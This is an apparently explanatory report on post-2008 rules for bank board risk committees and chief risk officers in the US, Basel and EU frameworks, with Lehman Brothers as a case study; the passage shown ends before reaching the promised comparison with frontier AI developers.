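# Board Risk Committees and Independent Chief Risk Officers in Banking, and Whether the Rules Could Apply to Frontier AI Developers

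## Why the 2008 crisis led to rules about boards and risk officers

A board risk committee is a group of company directors who oversee how the whole firm manages risk. A chief risk officer (CRO) is the senior executive who heads the staff that measure and check those risks, and who has no responsibility for earning revenue. Many large banks had one or both before 2008. After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, when some of the world's largest financial firms failed and governments propped up many others, regulators in the United States and Europe required large banks to have both and to give the CRO direct access to the board. They hoped that better-informed directors and a risk officer who was harder to ignore would restrain executives who were taking too much risk. How well this worked at banks bears on whether it would work at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most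 capable general-purpose AI models.

### Boards, committees and risk officers

Shareholders elect a company's board of directors. The board hires and can dismiss the chief executive, approves the strategy and oversees management, but it does not run the business. Most directors of a large bank have other commitments, meet periodically, and learn about the firm largely from the executives they oversee. An independent director has no recent employment, family or material business tie to the firm, though rulebooks define these ties differently. Such a director can contradict the chief executive without risking a salary or contract.

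Boards hand much of their detailed work to committees. On the audit committee, the most familiar example, a few directors check that the accounts are reliable so that the rest of the board can use them. *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2021) describes a risk committee as an audit committee for measures of risk. A bank that mostly lends to households and small firms can see most of its risk in its accounts, but a bank that trades derivatives has to rely on forward-looking estimates. There is no rulebook for these estimates like the one for accounting, so somebody on the board has to find out whether to believe them. Committees also have drawbacks, since their members can form a clique and the other directors can stop paying attention.

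The risk function, led by the CRO, produces the estimates. Its staff are separate from the business lines and measure risks, set or check limits, and report breaches. Direct board access means the CRO can report to the board or its risk committee without going through the chief executive. Without that access, the chief executive decides what the directors hear and can block warnings about his or her own conduct.

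### How a risk limit works

A board first sets the bank's risk appetite, the amount of risk the bank will accept. The bank then turns that appetite into numerical limits for the whole firm and for each business, because a general statement of caution constrains nobody. A common measure of trading risk is value-at-risk, an estimate of the most a portfolio should lose over a set period at a given level of confidence. A desk with a one-day value-at-risk of $10 million at 99 percent confidence should lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in a hundred.

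Suppose a bond desk has a risk limit of $10 million. On Tuesday the traders buy a large block of corporate bonds, and the overnight calculation puts the desk's risk at $13 million. The next morning, a risk analyst who does not work for the desk reports the breach to the head of trading and the CRO. The desk can sell some bonds, hedge them, or ask for a temporary exception. If the head of trading thinks the bonds are cheap and keeps them, and other desks make the same bet, the whole bank could exceed its board-approved limit within a month. The CRO would then take the matter to the board's risk committee. The directors would ask why the bank went over, what management will do to reduce the risk, and by when. They could insist on a reduction, or they could raise the bank's limit, which would end the breach without reducing the risk.

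Raising a risk limit is sometimes right, because the bank may have grown or may have set the limit too low. But a limit that can be raised doesn't restrain a bank by itself, because people must argue over whether to keep it, and the outcome depends on who can win that argument.

Bankers and regulators call this division of work the three lines of defence. The business units take the risks and are responsible for them, so the bond desk must know its position and keep within its ceiling. The risk function checks the desk's numbers and reports breaches. Internal audit checks both, for instance testing whether the overnight calculation captured every bond and whether the analyst's reports reached the right people. This assumes that risk staff do not depend on the traders for pay or promotion, and that someone senior will back the risk staff in a dispute.

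### What the official inquiries found

Supervisors began looking for explanations before the crisis peaked. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008) compared firms that had lost heavily with those that had not. It drew on meetings in November 2007 between officials from seven agencies in five countries and senior managers at eleven of the largest banks and securities firms. At some firms, managers had warned senior executives about risky assets as early as the summer of 2006, which left up to a year to sell or hedge while that was still cheap. At some of the firms with larger losses, senior management had pushed for growth, and business lines had apparently been free to exceed their balance sheet limits.

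The supervisors observed that nobody cited a lack of independence in the risk function as a problem at these eleven firms, which does not fit well with the rules that followed. They thought risk managers needed authority as well as independence, and noticed that risk staff at the firms in greater difficulty worked less with the people running the businesses. It is much harder for a regulator to give risk managers authority than to prescribe a reporting line. The comparison was small, though, and rested mainly on conversations held after the managers knew who had lost money.

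By October 2009 the group had members from seven countries and a harsher view. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009) lists four failures of governance:

- Boards and senior managers would not or could not set an acceptable level of risk, measure it and keep to it.
- Firms favoured risk takers over independent risk managers.
- Pay schemes worked against the firm's own controls.
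- Fragmented computer systems hid the size of the risks.

Several senior managers admitted to the supervisors that their firms had been taking risks different from those their boards perceived.

In the same exercise, the supervisors asked twenty large firms to rate themselves, in the first quarter of 2009, against recommendations from the previous year's studies. Nineteen rated themselves fully aligned on risk committees and sixteen on the role of the CRO. The Senior Supervisors Group judged the ratings too generous overall. It classed changes such as new reporting lines as "low-hanging fruit", and said it was not yet clear that they had improved governance. This was an early hint that having a committee might prove little on its own. Many firms had only just strengthened their risk functions, so the ratings do not show what existed in 2006. However, most of these firms believed they met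 the recommendations more than a year before Congress wrote a standard into law.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the causes of the crisis, named "dramatic failures of corporate governance and risk management" at many important institutions as a key cause, in a passage that Stulz and colleagues quote. The commission reported in 2011, after Congress had legislated in July 2010, so its finding cannot have prompted the law, though it is often the first that people cite.

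### Lehman Brothers

The fullest record of a single firm concerns Lehman Brothers, a New York investment bank that filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, the largest bankruptcy ever filed. Lehman had a chief risk officer, and its board had a Finance and Risk Committee. The bankruptcy examiner, Anton Valukas, interviewed more than 250 people and reviewed some 35 million pages of documents to establish why the firm failed. In *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner*, Valukas (2010) told Congress that Lehman's risk models calculated the firm's risks accurately and correctly showed that it was over its limits.

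Lehman compared its risk with a firm-wide limit every day, and had assured the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that this limit was a "binding constraint on its risk-taking". In May 2007 it committed to its largest single investment, in the apartment owner Archstone, although it was clear beforehand that the deal would take the firm over the limit. Management then raised the limit. Lehman persistently exceeded the new limit in the second half of 2007, and ended the breach at the end of the year by raising the limit again. The limit rose from $2.3 billion in December 2006 to $4.0 billion in December 2007.

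Other controls at Lehman also failed. Management stopped applying a cap on the size of single transactions in late 2006 because the firm had lost profitable business as a result of it, and by July 2007 Lehman had committed to about 30 deals that exceeded the cap. Its stress tests, which estimate losses under imagined market shocks, left out commercial real estate, one of its largest risks. The tests that the SEC saw all showed losses below $4 billion. In 2008, Lehman ran experimental tests that included the omitted assets, and one showed a loss of $9.4 billion and another $13.4 billion.

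The directors knew some of this. Lehman reported breaches of its limits to the board, though not always promptly or in enough detail. Wishnick recounts in *The Federal Reserve's Risk Committee Regime* that the board tolerated some increases in risk that it knew about and failed to find out the extent of others. The post-crisis rules address the second failure better than the first. A CRO with direct board access can tell directors about risks they have missed, but can do little if they know about a breach and agree with the chief executive that the deal is worth it.

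Valukas found one clear defect in Lehman's structure. In 2006 and 2007 its risk function reported to the head of a business line, which SEC rules did not allow. Overall, he thought the procedures were adequate, and he blamed the managers who ignored them and the regulator that let them do so. In October 2007 SEC staff learned that Lehman was more than 20 percent over a limit it had recently increased. They asked whether the firm had properly escalated the breach internally, and did nothing more. The Federal Reserve had no supervisory role. Bernanke (2010), then the Fed's chairman, explained in *Lessons from the failure of Lehman Brothers* that Lehman owned no commercial bank, and federal law let it own an insured savings association without coming under the Fed's supervision.

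Corporate law offered no remedy either. Valukas concluded that investments such as Archstone gave rise to no viable legal claims, because the executives had mistakenly believed they would be profitable. Changing how directors and officers behaved would therefore require a new rule.

### Two designs in Congress

By 2009, senators of both parties were blaming boards. At a hearing that year, Jack Reed, a Democrat, called banks "incapable" of monitoring their risks because their governance had broken down, and Jim Bunning, a Republican, wanted to hold directors accountable. Two bills from that year addressed this criticism by requiring risk committees, and Wishnick explains how the bills differed.

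Senators Charles Schumer and Maria Cantwell treated risk committees as a matter of investor protection. Their Shareholder Bill of Rights Act would have required one at public companies in every industry, left the SEC to write and enforce the details, and placed the requirement among measures to give shareholders more control over boards. Senator Christopher Dodd's Restoring American Financial Stability Act treated the committees as part of prudential regulation, the rules meant to keep banks solvent and the financial system stable. It would have required them only at large financial institutions, had a new Agency for Financial Stability write the rules, and placed the requirement alongside other controls on financial risk-taking.

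The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 largely adopted Dodd's design. It gave the job to the Federal Reserve instead of the proposed agency, but kept the focus on finance. Under Section 165, the Fed must require risk committees that oversee risk management across the whole enterprise and include independent directors and at least one experienced risk expert. The Fed added the CRO requirement in a 2014 regulation.

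The choice between the bills decides whose interests the committee should serve. Shareholders and the public both prefer a bank that survives, but they can disagree about how large a chance of failure to accept, because shareholders keep the gains from a bet that pays off while others share the losses from one that ruins the bank. A committee serving financial stability would therefore have to turn down some bets that a committee seeking the best level of risk for shareholders would accept. Lehman's losses, for example, spread across the economy, but Wishnick finds it hard to say whether the gambles it took in its last year, judged when it made them, went against its shareholders' interests, since a firm facing failure may have only drastic bets left.

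Scholars disagree about whether Congress mainly wanted to protect shareholders or the financial system. Stulz and colleagues infer from the mandate's focus on publicly traded banks that legislators saw a missing committee as a governance failure that hurt shareholders and, as a consequence, endangered the system. This is a reasonable inference, since a privately held bank of the same size could do the same damage. But the rest of the evidence favours Wishnick's reading that Congress mainly wanted to protect the financial system. Congress limited the mandate to finance, chose a bank supervisor to run it, and tied the Fed's standards to the soundness of banks and the stability of the system. The Act left open how far the Fed would require directors, whom shareholders elect, to serve that purpose.

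### What banks already had

Legislators acted on a plausible diagnosis with little research behind it. Stulz and colleagues know of no scientific evidence from the time that forcing a bank to set up a risk committee would help either its owners or the financial system. Many large banks already had a committee before the law required one. Of the 95 American banks in Stulz and colleagues' data with more than $10 billion in assets, the original threshold for the Dodd-Frank mandate, 34 had a risk committee in 2006, and more than half did by 2009, the year before the Act. Supervisors may have been pressing boards informally, or the crisis may have frightened directors into acting; the data don't show which. Even among smaller banks, which the mandate did not cover, 39 percent had a committee by 2018.

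CROs were common too. When the Senior Supervisors Group described the management teams of its eleven firms in early 2008, it listed the chief risk officer next to the chief executive as standard. So for many of the largest banks, the law fixed the duties and membership of bodies that already existed and prevented the banks from abolishing them. It is hard to tell from the counts how much that changed, because Stulz and colleagues identified risk committees by the word "risk" in their names, a test that Lehman's Finance and Risk Committee would have passed.

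## What the United States rules require

In section 165(h) of the *Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act*, Congress ordered the Federal Reserve to require a risk committee at every publicly traded bank holding company (a company that controls one or more banks) with at least $10 billion in assets. Congress left most of the detail to the Fed, including how many of the committee's members should be independent directors. The Fed could also extend the requirement to smaller publicly traded companies, as Bank Director's *A New Mandate for Risk Management* pointed out, but never did.

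The Act also covers some companies that are not banks. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of federal regulators, can place a large financial company under the Fed's supervision if its failure could endanger the financial system. *Title 12, §5365*, as published by PolicyRisk, requires such a company to set up a risk committee within a year of receiving final notice of that decision if its shares trade publicly.

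Section 165(h) does not require a chief risk officer. The Fed added that requirement under a broader instruction elsewhere in section 165 to set overall risk management requirements for large bank holding companies. *Banking Brief* (2012) described that instruction while the Fed's rule was still a proposal.

### Which companies the Fed's rule covers

The Fed published its final rule in March 2014 as part of Regulation YY, which contains its enhanced standards for large banks. Listed companies with between $10 billion and $50 billion in assets needed a committee with a written charter and quarterly meetings, but no CRO. Companies above $50 billion needed both a committee and a CRO, whether or not they were listed. The Fed went further than section 165(h), which covers only listed companies, and this matters to anyone who wants to copy the model at privately held firms.

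In May 2018 Congress loosened the rules by raising the threshold for requiring a risk committee from $10 billion to $50 billion, and the general threshold for the Fed's enhanced standards from $50 billion to $250 billion. The Fed may still apply individual standards to companies starting at $100 billion. Congress also preserved the Fed's power to tailor its standards to a single company based on its size, riskiness and complexity (the provision appears in CounselStack's notes to the statute).

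The Fed revised its rule in November 2019 to match the amended statute. The rule no longer covered listed companies with $10 billion to $50 billion in assets. The Fed kept the CRO requirement for companies with $50 billion to $100 billion, although the statute now required them to have only a risk committee.

The current provisions are in three places. The Federal Reserve's *Risk Committee Requirement for Bank Holding Companies* covers American companies with $50 billion to $100 billion in assets. *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), covers larger American companies. *Risk-management and risk-committee requirements for foreign banking organizations*, also in the eCFR, covers foreign banks with a modest American business.

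| Company | Committee | Risk officer |
|---|---|---|
| US bank holding company, $50 billion to under $100 billion | Risk committee of the board | CRO who reports to the committee and the chief executive |
| US bank holding company, $100 billion or more | The same, with added duties over liquidity | The same |
| Foreign bank with at least $100 billion worldwide and under $50 billion in the US | Yearly certification that a committee of the global board oversees US risks | No US officer required |
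| Foreign bank with at least $100 billion worldwide and $50 billion to under $100 billion in the US | US risk committee | US CRO who reports to that committee and the global CRO |

Separate provisions apply to foreign banks with larger American operations. Savings and loan holding companies above $50 billion also have their own rule, the eCFR's *Risk committee requirement for covered savings and loan holding companies*. It is worded almost the same as the rule for bank holding companies.

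A company has about two years to prepare after its average assets reach $50 billion, because its duties begin in the ninth quarter after that. It can drop the committee only after its assets have stayed below $50 billion for four quarters in a row, so it cannot escape the rule by shrinking briefly at the end of a year.

The Fed has not changed the committee and CRO provisions since 2019. It amended Regulation YY in the autumn of 2026, but those changes concern stress tests, according to its November update (Federal Reserve 2026).

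### What the committee must do

The committee approves and periodically reviews the company's risk-management policies, and it oversees the company's risk-management framework worldwide. The framework is the set of policies and systems the company uses to handle risk. It must cover how staff identify and report risks, how the company corrects weaknesses, which managers and employees are responsible for which risks, how the risk function stays independent, and how risk management connects with pay.

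So the committee decides how the company will manage risk, but the rule does not require it to decide on any particular deal. A board in Lehman's position could approve a sound policy on large investments, leave a purchase like Archstone to management, and still comply with this part of Regulation YY.

The full board must approve a written charter for the committee. The Fed did not prescribe the purpose the charter should set, which Wishnick considers a missed opportunity. A charter can put either the financial system or the shareholders first and still satisfy the rule. The Fed also did not regulate committee members' pay, so directors who hold the company's shares can gain from the risks they oversee. Wishnick acknowledges that rules on charters and directors' pay could make it harder to recruit directors and to get information to the board. These drawbacks are real, but the Fed has not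 tested how large they are.

The committee must report directly to the board and have risk management as its "sole and exclusive function". A company cannot satisfy the rule by giving the work to its audit committee, which would have to divide its time between risk and the accounts. Lehman's Finance and Risk Committee would have had to give up its finance work or split in two. A director can still sit on both the risk and audit committees, because the restriction applies to the committee and not to its members. The chair must be an outsider, and at least one member must have experience managing risk at large, complex financial firms.

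The committee must meet and receive a report from the CRO at least once a quarter. It must also keep full records of its proceedings, including its decisions about risk. Supervisors can use those records to find out what the directors heard and what they did about it. Four meetings a year is a low minimum for a bank with a large trading business, since a trading desk can exceed its limit and return below it several times between meetings.

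Companies above $100 billion have more specific duties for liquidity, the ability to pay out cash when depositors and lenders ask for it. The committee, or a subcommittee of directors, must approve the contingency funding plan every year, which sets out how the company would raise cash in an emergency. The committee must also approve any material change to the plan before management makes it. The full board must approve an acceptable level of liquidity risk each year and check at least twice a year whether the company is within it. The committee provisions contain no equivalent for credit or trading risk. They require policies and limits, but do not require the directors to approve a figure for how much the company could lose.

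### What the chief risk officer must do

The rule requires the CRO to have experience identifying, assessing and managing risk at large, complex financial firms. The CRO oversees the setting of enterprise-wide risk limits and the monitoring of businesses' compliance with them. The CRO also oversees the policies and systems in the framework and the testing of the company's risk controls.

The CRO must also report emerging risks and weaknesses in risk management to the committee, and must resolve those weaknesses "in a timely manner". Resolving them is harder than reporting them, because the rule gives the CRO no authority over the businesses where they arise. If the head of a trading division refuses to pay for a better system to value its bonds, the CRO has to persuade either the chief executive or the committee to insist on it.

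Regulation YY also gives the CRO discretion over which breaches of risk limits to report to the committee. If a bond desk exceeds its limit, the CRO must make sure the breach is noticed, but has to report it to the directors only if it reveals a weakness in risk management or an emerging risk. The CRO decides whether it does, and can decide under pressure that it does not.

The company must ensure that the CRO's compensation and other incentives are "consistent with providing an objective assessment" of the company's risks. A bonus tied to the trading desks' profits would be hard to defend. The rule is otherwise vague. It does not ban share awards, cap bonuses or require the risk committee to set the amount of the CRO's pay.

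Under the best-known provision, the CRO must report directly to both the risk committee and the chief executive. The CRO therefore cannot answer only to the finance chief or the head of a business line, and the chief executive cannot lawfully act as an intermediary between the CRO and the committee. But the chief executive sees the CRO far more often than the directors do and usually has more influence over the CRO's career.

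The Fed's requirements for the US CRO are somewhat different at foreign banks with $50 billion to $100 billion in American assets. The US CRO must work in the United States and be employed by an American part of the group. Unless the Fed approves another arrangement, the US CRO reports to the US risk committee and the group's global CRO, and so need not report to the head of the American business. The US CRO must also regularly give the Fed information about material risks and meet with it to assess compliance. The rule for American companies does not require this contact. The Fed probably included it because a foreign bank's senior managers are abroad and hard to reach, but the provision shows that a regulator can require direct contact with a risk officer.

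### The OCC's Heightened Standards

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has gone into much more detail than the Fed. In 2010 it began informally pressing large banks to meet what it called "heightened expectations", and in 2014 it turned these into written guidelines, the Heightened Standards. The guidelines apply to the bank itself, while the Fed's rule applies to the holding company above it. They cover national banks, federal savings associations and insured federal branches of foreign banks with at least $50 billion in assets, as well as smaller banks that share a parent with a covered one. They do not cover state-chartered banks of any size.

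The guidelines mostly use "should" where Regulation YY uses "must". They still have legal force, because the OCC can demand a compliance plan from a bank that falls short and issue an enforceable order if the bank does not submit or follow the plan.

The OCC calls the senior risk officer a chief risk executive, a post that its *Director's Reference Guide* treats as another name for the CRO. This person must be one level below the chief executive, and a bank may have more than one. The OCC guidelines protect the position in ways that Regulation YY does not:

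- The board or its risk committee approves every decision to appoint or remove the chief risk executive.
- The board or its risk committee approves the chief risk executive's annual pay and any change in salary.
- The chief risk executive has unrestricted access to the board and its committees.
- No executive of a front-line unit may oversee the risk function.

A front-line unit is any part of the bank that is accountable for a risk and that earns revenue, cuts costs, supports customer services or provides technology. The definition is deliberately wide and covers a computing department whose failure could shut down payments, as well as traders and lenders. It ordinarily excludes legal departments.

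Front-line units must assess their own risks continuously, adopt written policies with risk limits, and follow the risk function's policies. They must also recruit enough capable staff to do this work themselves rather than leave it all to the risk function. When setting front-line pay, a bank should consider the problems that risk staff and auditors have found and how quickly the unit fixed them, which gives a trader a personal reason to answer the risk function's questions.

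The most demanding provisions, in the OCC's guidelines, deal with disagreement. If the risk function's assessment of a material risk differs from a business unit's, the risk function should tell the chief executive and the board or its risk committee. It should tell the directors if its assessment differs from the chief executive's, or if the chief executive is ignoring the bank's framework or letting business units ignore it. Regulation YY allows a CRO to take a dispute with the chief executive to the risk committee, while the OCC's guidelines make reporting it part of the job. That may make reporting easier, because the CRO can present it as an obligation rather than a personal challenge.

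The guidelines also say that a bank should have a written statement of its risk appetite, with numerical limits that take account of its earnings, capital and liquidity. The board or risk committee should approve the statement at least once a year, and the limits for individual businesses should not add up to more than the statement allows. If Lehman had been a national bank under these guidelines, its management could not properly have raised a limit in the statement without going to the directors, who might well have agreed.

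The bank should also rank breaches by severity and decide in advance when to inform the board, internal audit and the OCC. It must record in writing how it resolved each breach or plans to, and repeated breaches should have consequences for the people responsible. A bank that resolved every breach by raising the limit would therefore have a written record of doing so.

### The proposal to narrow the guidelines

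In December 2025 the OCC (2025) proposed to raise the threshold for the Heightened Standards from $50 billion to $700 billion. The number of covered institutions would fall from 38 to eight, and the number of banking groups that own them would fall from 31 to five. The OCC could still apply the guidelines to a smaller bank with highly complex or unusually risky operations, but it expects to do so only in extraordinary circumstances.

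In the full notice, the OCC (2025) argues that the guidelines are so prescriptive that only the largest and most complex banks can justify the burden. It says that smaller banks, if exempt, could design frameworks to suit their own businesses, and their boards would have more time for strategy, major risks and the supervision of management. OCC examiners could also spend less time checking procedures and more on risks likely to cause serious losses. The argument has some merit. A board that spends its meetings approving training programmes and self-assessments has less time to ask about the loan book, and a bank can make bad loans even when its paperwork is excellent.

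The evidence for the change is thin, however. The OCC cites its experience of supervising banks under the guidelines, but does not compare how banks did with and without them. It estimates the record-keeping burden at 3,776 hours for each bank, roughly the working year of two employees. That is a small figure for a bank with more than $50 billion in assets, but it leaves out directors' time and the cost of running the controls, which are probably much larger. The OCC also chose $700 billion partly for convenience. It first considered $500 billion, then moved to the higher figure to match a recent rule on bank capital.

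The notice also lists 32 questions, some of which go further than the proposal. The OCC asked whether it should rescind the guidelines altogether or reissue them as supervisory guidance. If it reissued them as guidance, the OCC could not take enforcement action against a bank, or formally criticise it, for failing to follow them, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in *OCC Proposes to Raise Threshold for Applying Guidelines Establishing Heightened Standards*.

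The OCC had not finalised the proposal by mid-November 2026. Comments closed on 2 March, and the OCC's list of bulletins up to 13 November includes no final version, so the guidelines still apply to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In April the OCC made one small amendment, which removed reputation from the risks that a bank's framework must cover. On the same day it published a rule against regulators' use of reputation risk.

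Other decisions suggest that the OCC is narrowing its supervision of banks. On 1 April 2026 it published its rescission of related guidelines on how large banks should plan to recover from severe stress. In August the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) finalised a rule that directs examiners to focus on material financial risks, as Sanneh (2026) reported in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*.

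In October 2023, the FDIC proposed governance and risk-management guidelines for state-chartered banks under its supervision that have $10 billion or more in assets. The proposal drew on the OCC's model but would have applied it to much smaller banks. The FDIC withdrew the proposal in March 2025, after a change of leadership.

If the OCC goes ahead, Regulation YY will still require a risk committee and a CRO at the holding companies of the banks that the OCC's standards no longer cover. The OCC cites Regulation YY, the Fed's rule, as one of the other laws that encourage good governance. But Regulation YY is a poor substitute when a CRO and a chief executive are in conflict, which is where it differs most from the OCC's standards.

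### What the rules do not give a risk officer

Neither the Fed nor the OCC gives the CRO a veto, even over an acquisition or new product that the CRO thinks is too dangerous. For companies above $100 billion, Regulation YY requires senior management as a group, not the CRO, to approve a significant new product's liquidity risk before launch. The CRO can report concerns to the committee, which must review the CRO's reports and record its decisions. The committee does not have to follow the CRO's advice or explain why it rejected a warning.

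The CRO also has little protection from dismissal. Regulation YY contains no provision on who hires or dismisses the CRO. Unless the company's own policies require the directors' consent, the chief executive can replace a CRO who, for example, tells the risk committee that commercial property lending has exceeded the company's limits, as long as the new CRO has suitable experience. The regulation does not require the company to give reasons, notify the Fed beforehand, or let the departing CRO speak to the committee.

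If the company's main subsidiary is a national bank and the same person is its chief risk executive, the Heightened Standards require the bank's board or risk committee to approve the removal. The directors could then ask about the property loans, though they could still side with the chief executive. The guidelines set no fixed term for the chief risk executive, do not limit the grounds for dismissal, and do not require the bank to tell the OCC why it wants a change. Under the December 2025 proposal, the guidelines would normally no longer cover a bank of this size, and neither agency's risk-governance rules would then require the chief executive to ask the directors before dismissing the CRO.

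## Basel principles and European rules for banks, insurers and investment firms

Since 2014, EU law has barred a bank's chief executive from dismissing its chief risk officer (CRO) without the approval of the directors who oversee management. The United Kingdom has a similar rule and also makes a bank's CRO personally answerable to regulators. Regulation YY has neither protection. The rule on dismissal follows international principles that are not legally binding.

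### What the Basel Committee recommends

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a group of central banks and bank supervisors that sets international standards for banks. It decides by consensus, and its decisions have no legal force under its *Charter*. Members commit to putting its standards into their own law, so the standards bind banks only through the resulting national rules.

The governance principles are weaker than most of the Committee's output because they are guidelines rather than standards. The Committee expects its members to implement standards in full, but only encourages them to adopt guidelines. Each country applies the governance principles "as the national authorities see fit".

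The Basel Committee's *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015) replaced guidance from 2010. In February 2026 the Committee proposed to condense these principles and its other guidance into a single online collection, about 75 percent shorter than the originals. According to its *Consolidated guidelines and sound practices* (2026), the Committee did not intend to add any new expectations. It conceded that some draft chapters might not match every member's current views. The Bank of Japan announced in November 2026 that the Committee had finalised the collection.

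The Basel Committee's draft chapter *Corporate governance* (2026) puts depositors' interests ahead of shareholders' in the governance of banks, particularly retail banks. Congress left unclear whose interests a bank's governance should serve.

The Basel text recommends a risk committee for every bank and says countries should require one at systemically important banks, those whose failure could damage the financial system. Most members should be independent, and the chair should not also chair the board or another committee. The committee advises the board on risk appetite, reviews risk policies at least once a year and oversees the CRO. It can also handle related work such as finance, so Lehman's Finance and Risk Committee could have kept both responsibilities. The Basel text is stricter on reporting than the American rule, Regulation YY. It says the committee should regularly receive information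 on breaches of risk limits and plans to correct them, whereas Regulation YY leaves the CRO to judge which breaches to report.

The CRO should have "organisational stature", authority and the necessary skills. Stature is hard to define, but the Basel Committee lists some conditions for it:

- The CRO in principle holds no other executive post, such as finance chief.
- The CRO reports directly to the board or its risk committee, and can meet them without executive directors in the room.
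- The board or committee reviews and approves the CRO's performance, pay and budget.

The budget matters because a chief executive who cannot dismiss a CRO might still refuse to pay for enough analysts.

The board or its risk committee should approve any appointment or dismissal of the CRO. If a CRO is removed, the bank should disclose the removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. Disclosure and discussion with the supervisor let outsiders learn of a dispute when the directors side with the chief executive. But these steps apply to a CRO who "is removed", and a bank can often persuade an unwelcome executive to resign instead.

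The draft also mentions a veto, in a footnote about CROs who sit on the committee that approves a bank's loans. A CRO who has voted for a loan may be reluctant to criticise it later. Some banks therefore prefer to let the CRO block loans but not approve them. The Committee reports this practice but does not recommend a general veto.

### What EU law requires of banks

The EU's 2013 Capital Requirements Directive made several of these ideas compulsory by requiring member states to pass national laws that achieve its aims. Its provisions on risk officers came after the 2010 Basel guidance, which already called for the board to approve a CRO's removal in advance.

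Article 76 of the directive requires significant banks to have a risk committee whose members are all non-executive directors. Less significant banks can combine it with the audit committee if their supervisor permits. The committee must also check whether the prices of the bank's products reflect their risks, such as the risk of default on a mortgage, and present the board with a plan to correct any that do not. Regulation YY gives American risk committees no comparable task.

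The same article of the directive forbids a bank to remove its head of risk without prior approval from "the management body in its supervisory function". This phrase covers the different kinds of boards that European companies have. Many German companies, for example, have a management board of executives and a separate supervisory board that appoints and oversees them. In those companies, the supervisory board must approve the removal. Where a company has a single board, that board must approve it as part of its role of overseeing management.

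Company law gives some CROs stronger protection. If the CRO of a German stock corporation sits on its management board, the supervisory board needs good cause to dismiss him or her before the end of the term.

Article 76 also requires the risk function to take an active part in all material decisions about risk management. The European Banking Authority (EBA) explains, in an answer to a question about the directive, that the function must be able to report to the supervisory side of the board independently of senior management and warn it about particular risks. Under this rule, Lehman's risk staff would have had a right to take part in the decision about Archstone, though they could still have been overruled.

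National supervisors must make every effort to comply with the EBA's guidelines on internal governance, and must explain why if they do not. The guidelines extend the protection from removal to the heads of compliance and internal audit. When a significant bank removes either of them or its head of risk, its supervisor should be told promptly of the decision and the main reasons for it. The guidelines also allow a bank to give its head of risk a veto over decisions made below the level of the management body, such as a loan or a trading limit. If it does, it should define the veto's scope and how a business unit can appeal.

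### The 2024 amendments and key function holders

EU law was much less consistent about who could become a head of risk. Supervisors assessed board members, but the head of risk often sits below the board. Clifford Chance's *CRD6* (2024) notes that the directive had no framework for assessing heads of risk below board level, and DLA Piper (2025) found no harmonised rules for them across the EU.

In 2024 the EU extended the directive to key function holders through a revision known as CRD VI. These are people who have significant influence over a bank's direction but do not sit on its management body. They always include the finance chief and the heads of the internal control functions (risk, compliance and internal audit), according to Loyens & Loeff's *CRD VI and suitability requirements for key bank functions*.

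Every bank must check that its key function holders have the necessary skills, experience and integrity. At large banks the supervisor must also assess the finance chief and the heads of the control functions. A bank usually counts as large if it has at least €30 billion in assets, is systemically important or is one of the three largest in its country. Draft guidelines in ESMA and EBA's *Consultation paper joint ESMA EBA guidelines on the assessment of the suitability* (2026) would also let supervisors assess other key function holders on request. (ESMA is the EU's securities regulator.)

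A large bank has to submit a "suitability application" to its supervisor for these posts. For members of the management board, the application is due at least 30 working days before they start, according to A&L Goodbody's *EBA and ESMA commence consultations on suitability assessment reforms*. This deadline applies to the CRO if the CRO will sit on that board.

Vetting new CROs may have some effect on dismissals, even though CRD VI does not give supervisors a vote on them. A chief executive who gets the board to remove a difficult CRO must present a successor to the supervisor, whose staff can ask why the post is vacant. The supervisor will learn much less if it only checks the successor's qualifications.

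CRD VI also requires banks to write down the duties of each senior manager and key function holder, and to map how their responsibilities fit together. This makes it harder for executives to claim after a loss that someone else was responsible.

Countries have been slow to apply the amendments. They had until 10 January 2026 to pass national laws, and most of the measures were due to apply from the next day (DLA Piper, 2025). The European Commission later sent formal notices to 22 of the 27 member states for failing to transpose the directive fully. A&O Shearman's *European Commission takes action to ensure complete and timely transposition* lists the 22, which include France, Germany, Spain and Malta but not Italy.

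Some of the 22 have since acted. Germany has published its law, according to Regulation Tomorrow's tracker *CRD VI* (2025, updated in 2026). A&O Shearman's *Luxembourg CRD VI transposition is completed* reported that Luxembourg finished with an act of 5 May 2026. Mondaq's *Law of 5 May 2026 transposing CRD VI in Luxembourg* explains that the act applies the stricter suitability rules to key function holders as well as directors. EY's *CRD VI transposition* described progress after the deadline as uneven, with Austria at the draft stage. The delays mainly affect the vetting of new risk officers. The older rule against removing a head of risk without approval was already in force.

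### Key functions at insurers

Insurers had a key function model before banks did. Solvency II, the EU's regime for insurers, took effect in 2016 and requires every insurer to have four key functions: risk management, compliance, internal audit and an actuarial function, which checks whether the insurer has set aside enough money for future claims.

The people responsible for these functions must be "fit and proper". Fitness covers qualifications, knowledge and experience, and propriety covers reputation and integrity. The insurer must notify its supervisor when it appoints someone to one of these posts and supply the information needed to assess that person. It must also notify the supervisor if it replaces someone who no longer meets the test. EU law does not generally require the supervisor to approve appointments in advance, but some countries do.

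Each function must report to the insurer's board and promptly tell it about any major problem in its area. The actuarial function must also give an opinion on the insurer's overall underwriting policy, which determines what risks the insurer accepts and at what price. For example, if cheap flood insurance is attracting customers but the head of the actuarial function calculates that premiums will not cover the expected claims, they must tell the board, even if the sales director disagrees. The board can still keep the prices, but it would find it hard to claim later that it had not been told about the problem.

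Solvency II gives an insurer's head of risk less protection from dismissal than Article 76 gives a bank's. It does not require the board to approve a removal in advance, or require insurers to have a risk committee. If an insurer dismisses a capable head of risk after an argument over strategy, the supervisor will hear about the successor, possibly without learning of the argument.

### Smaller investment firms

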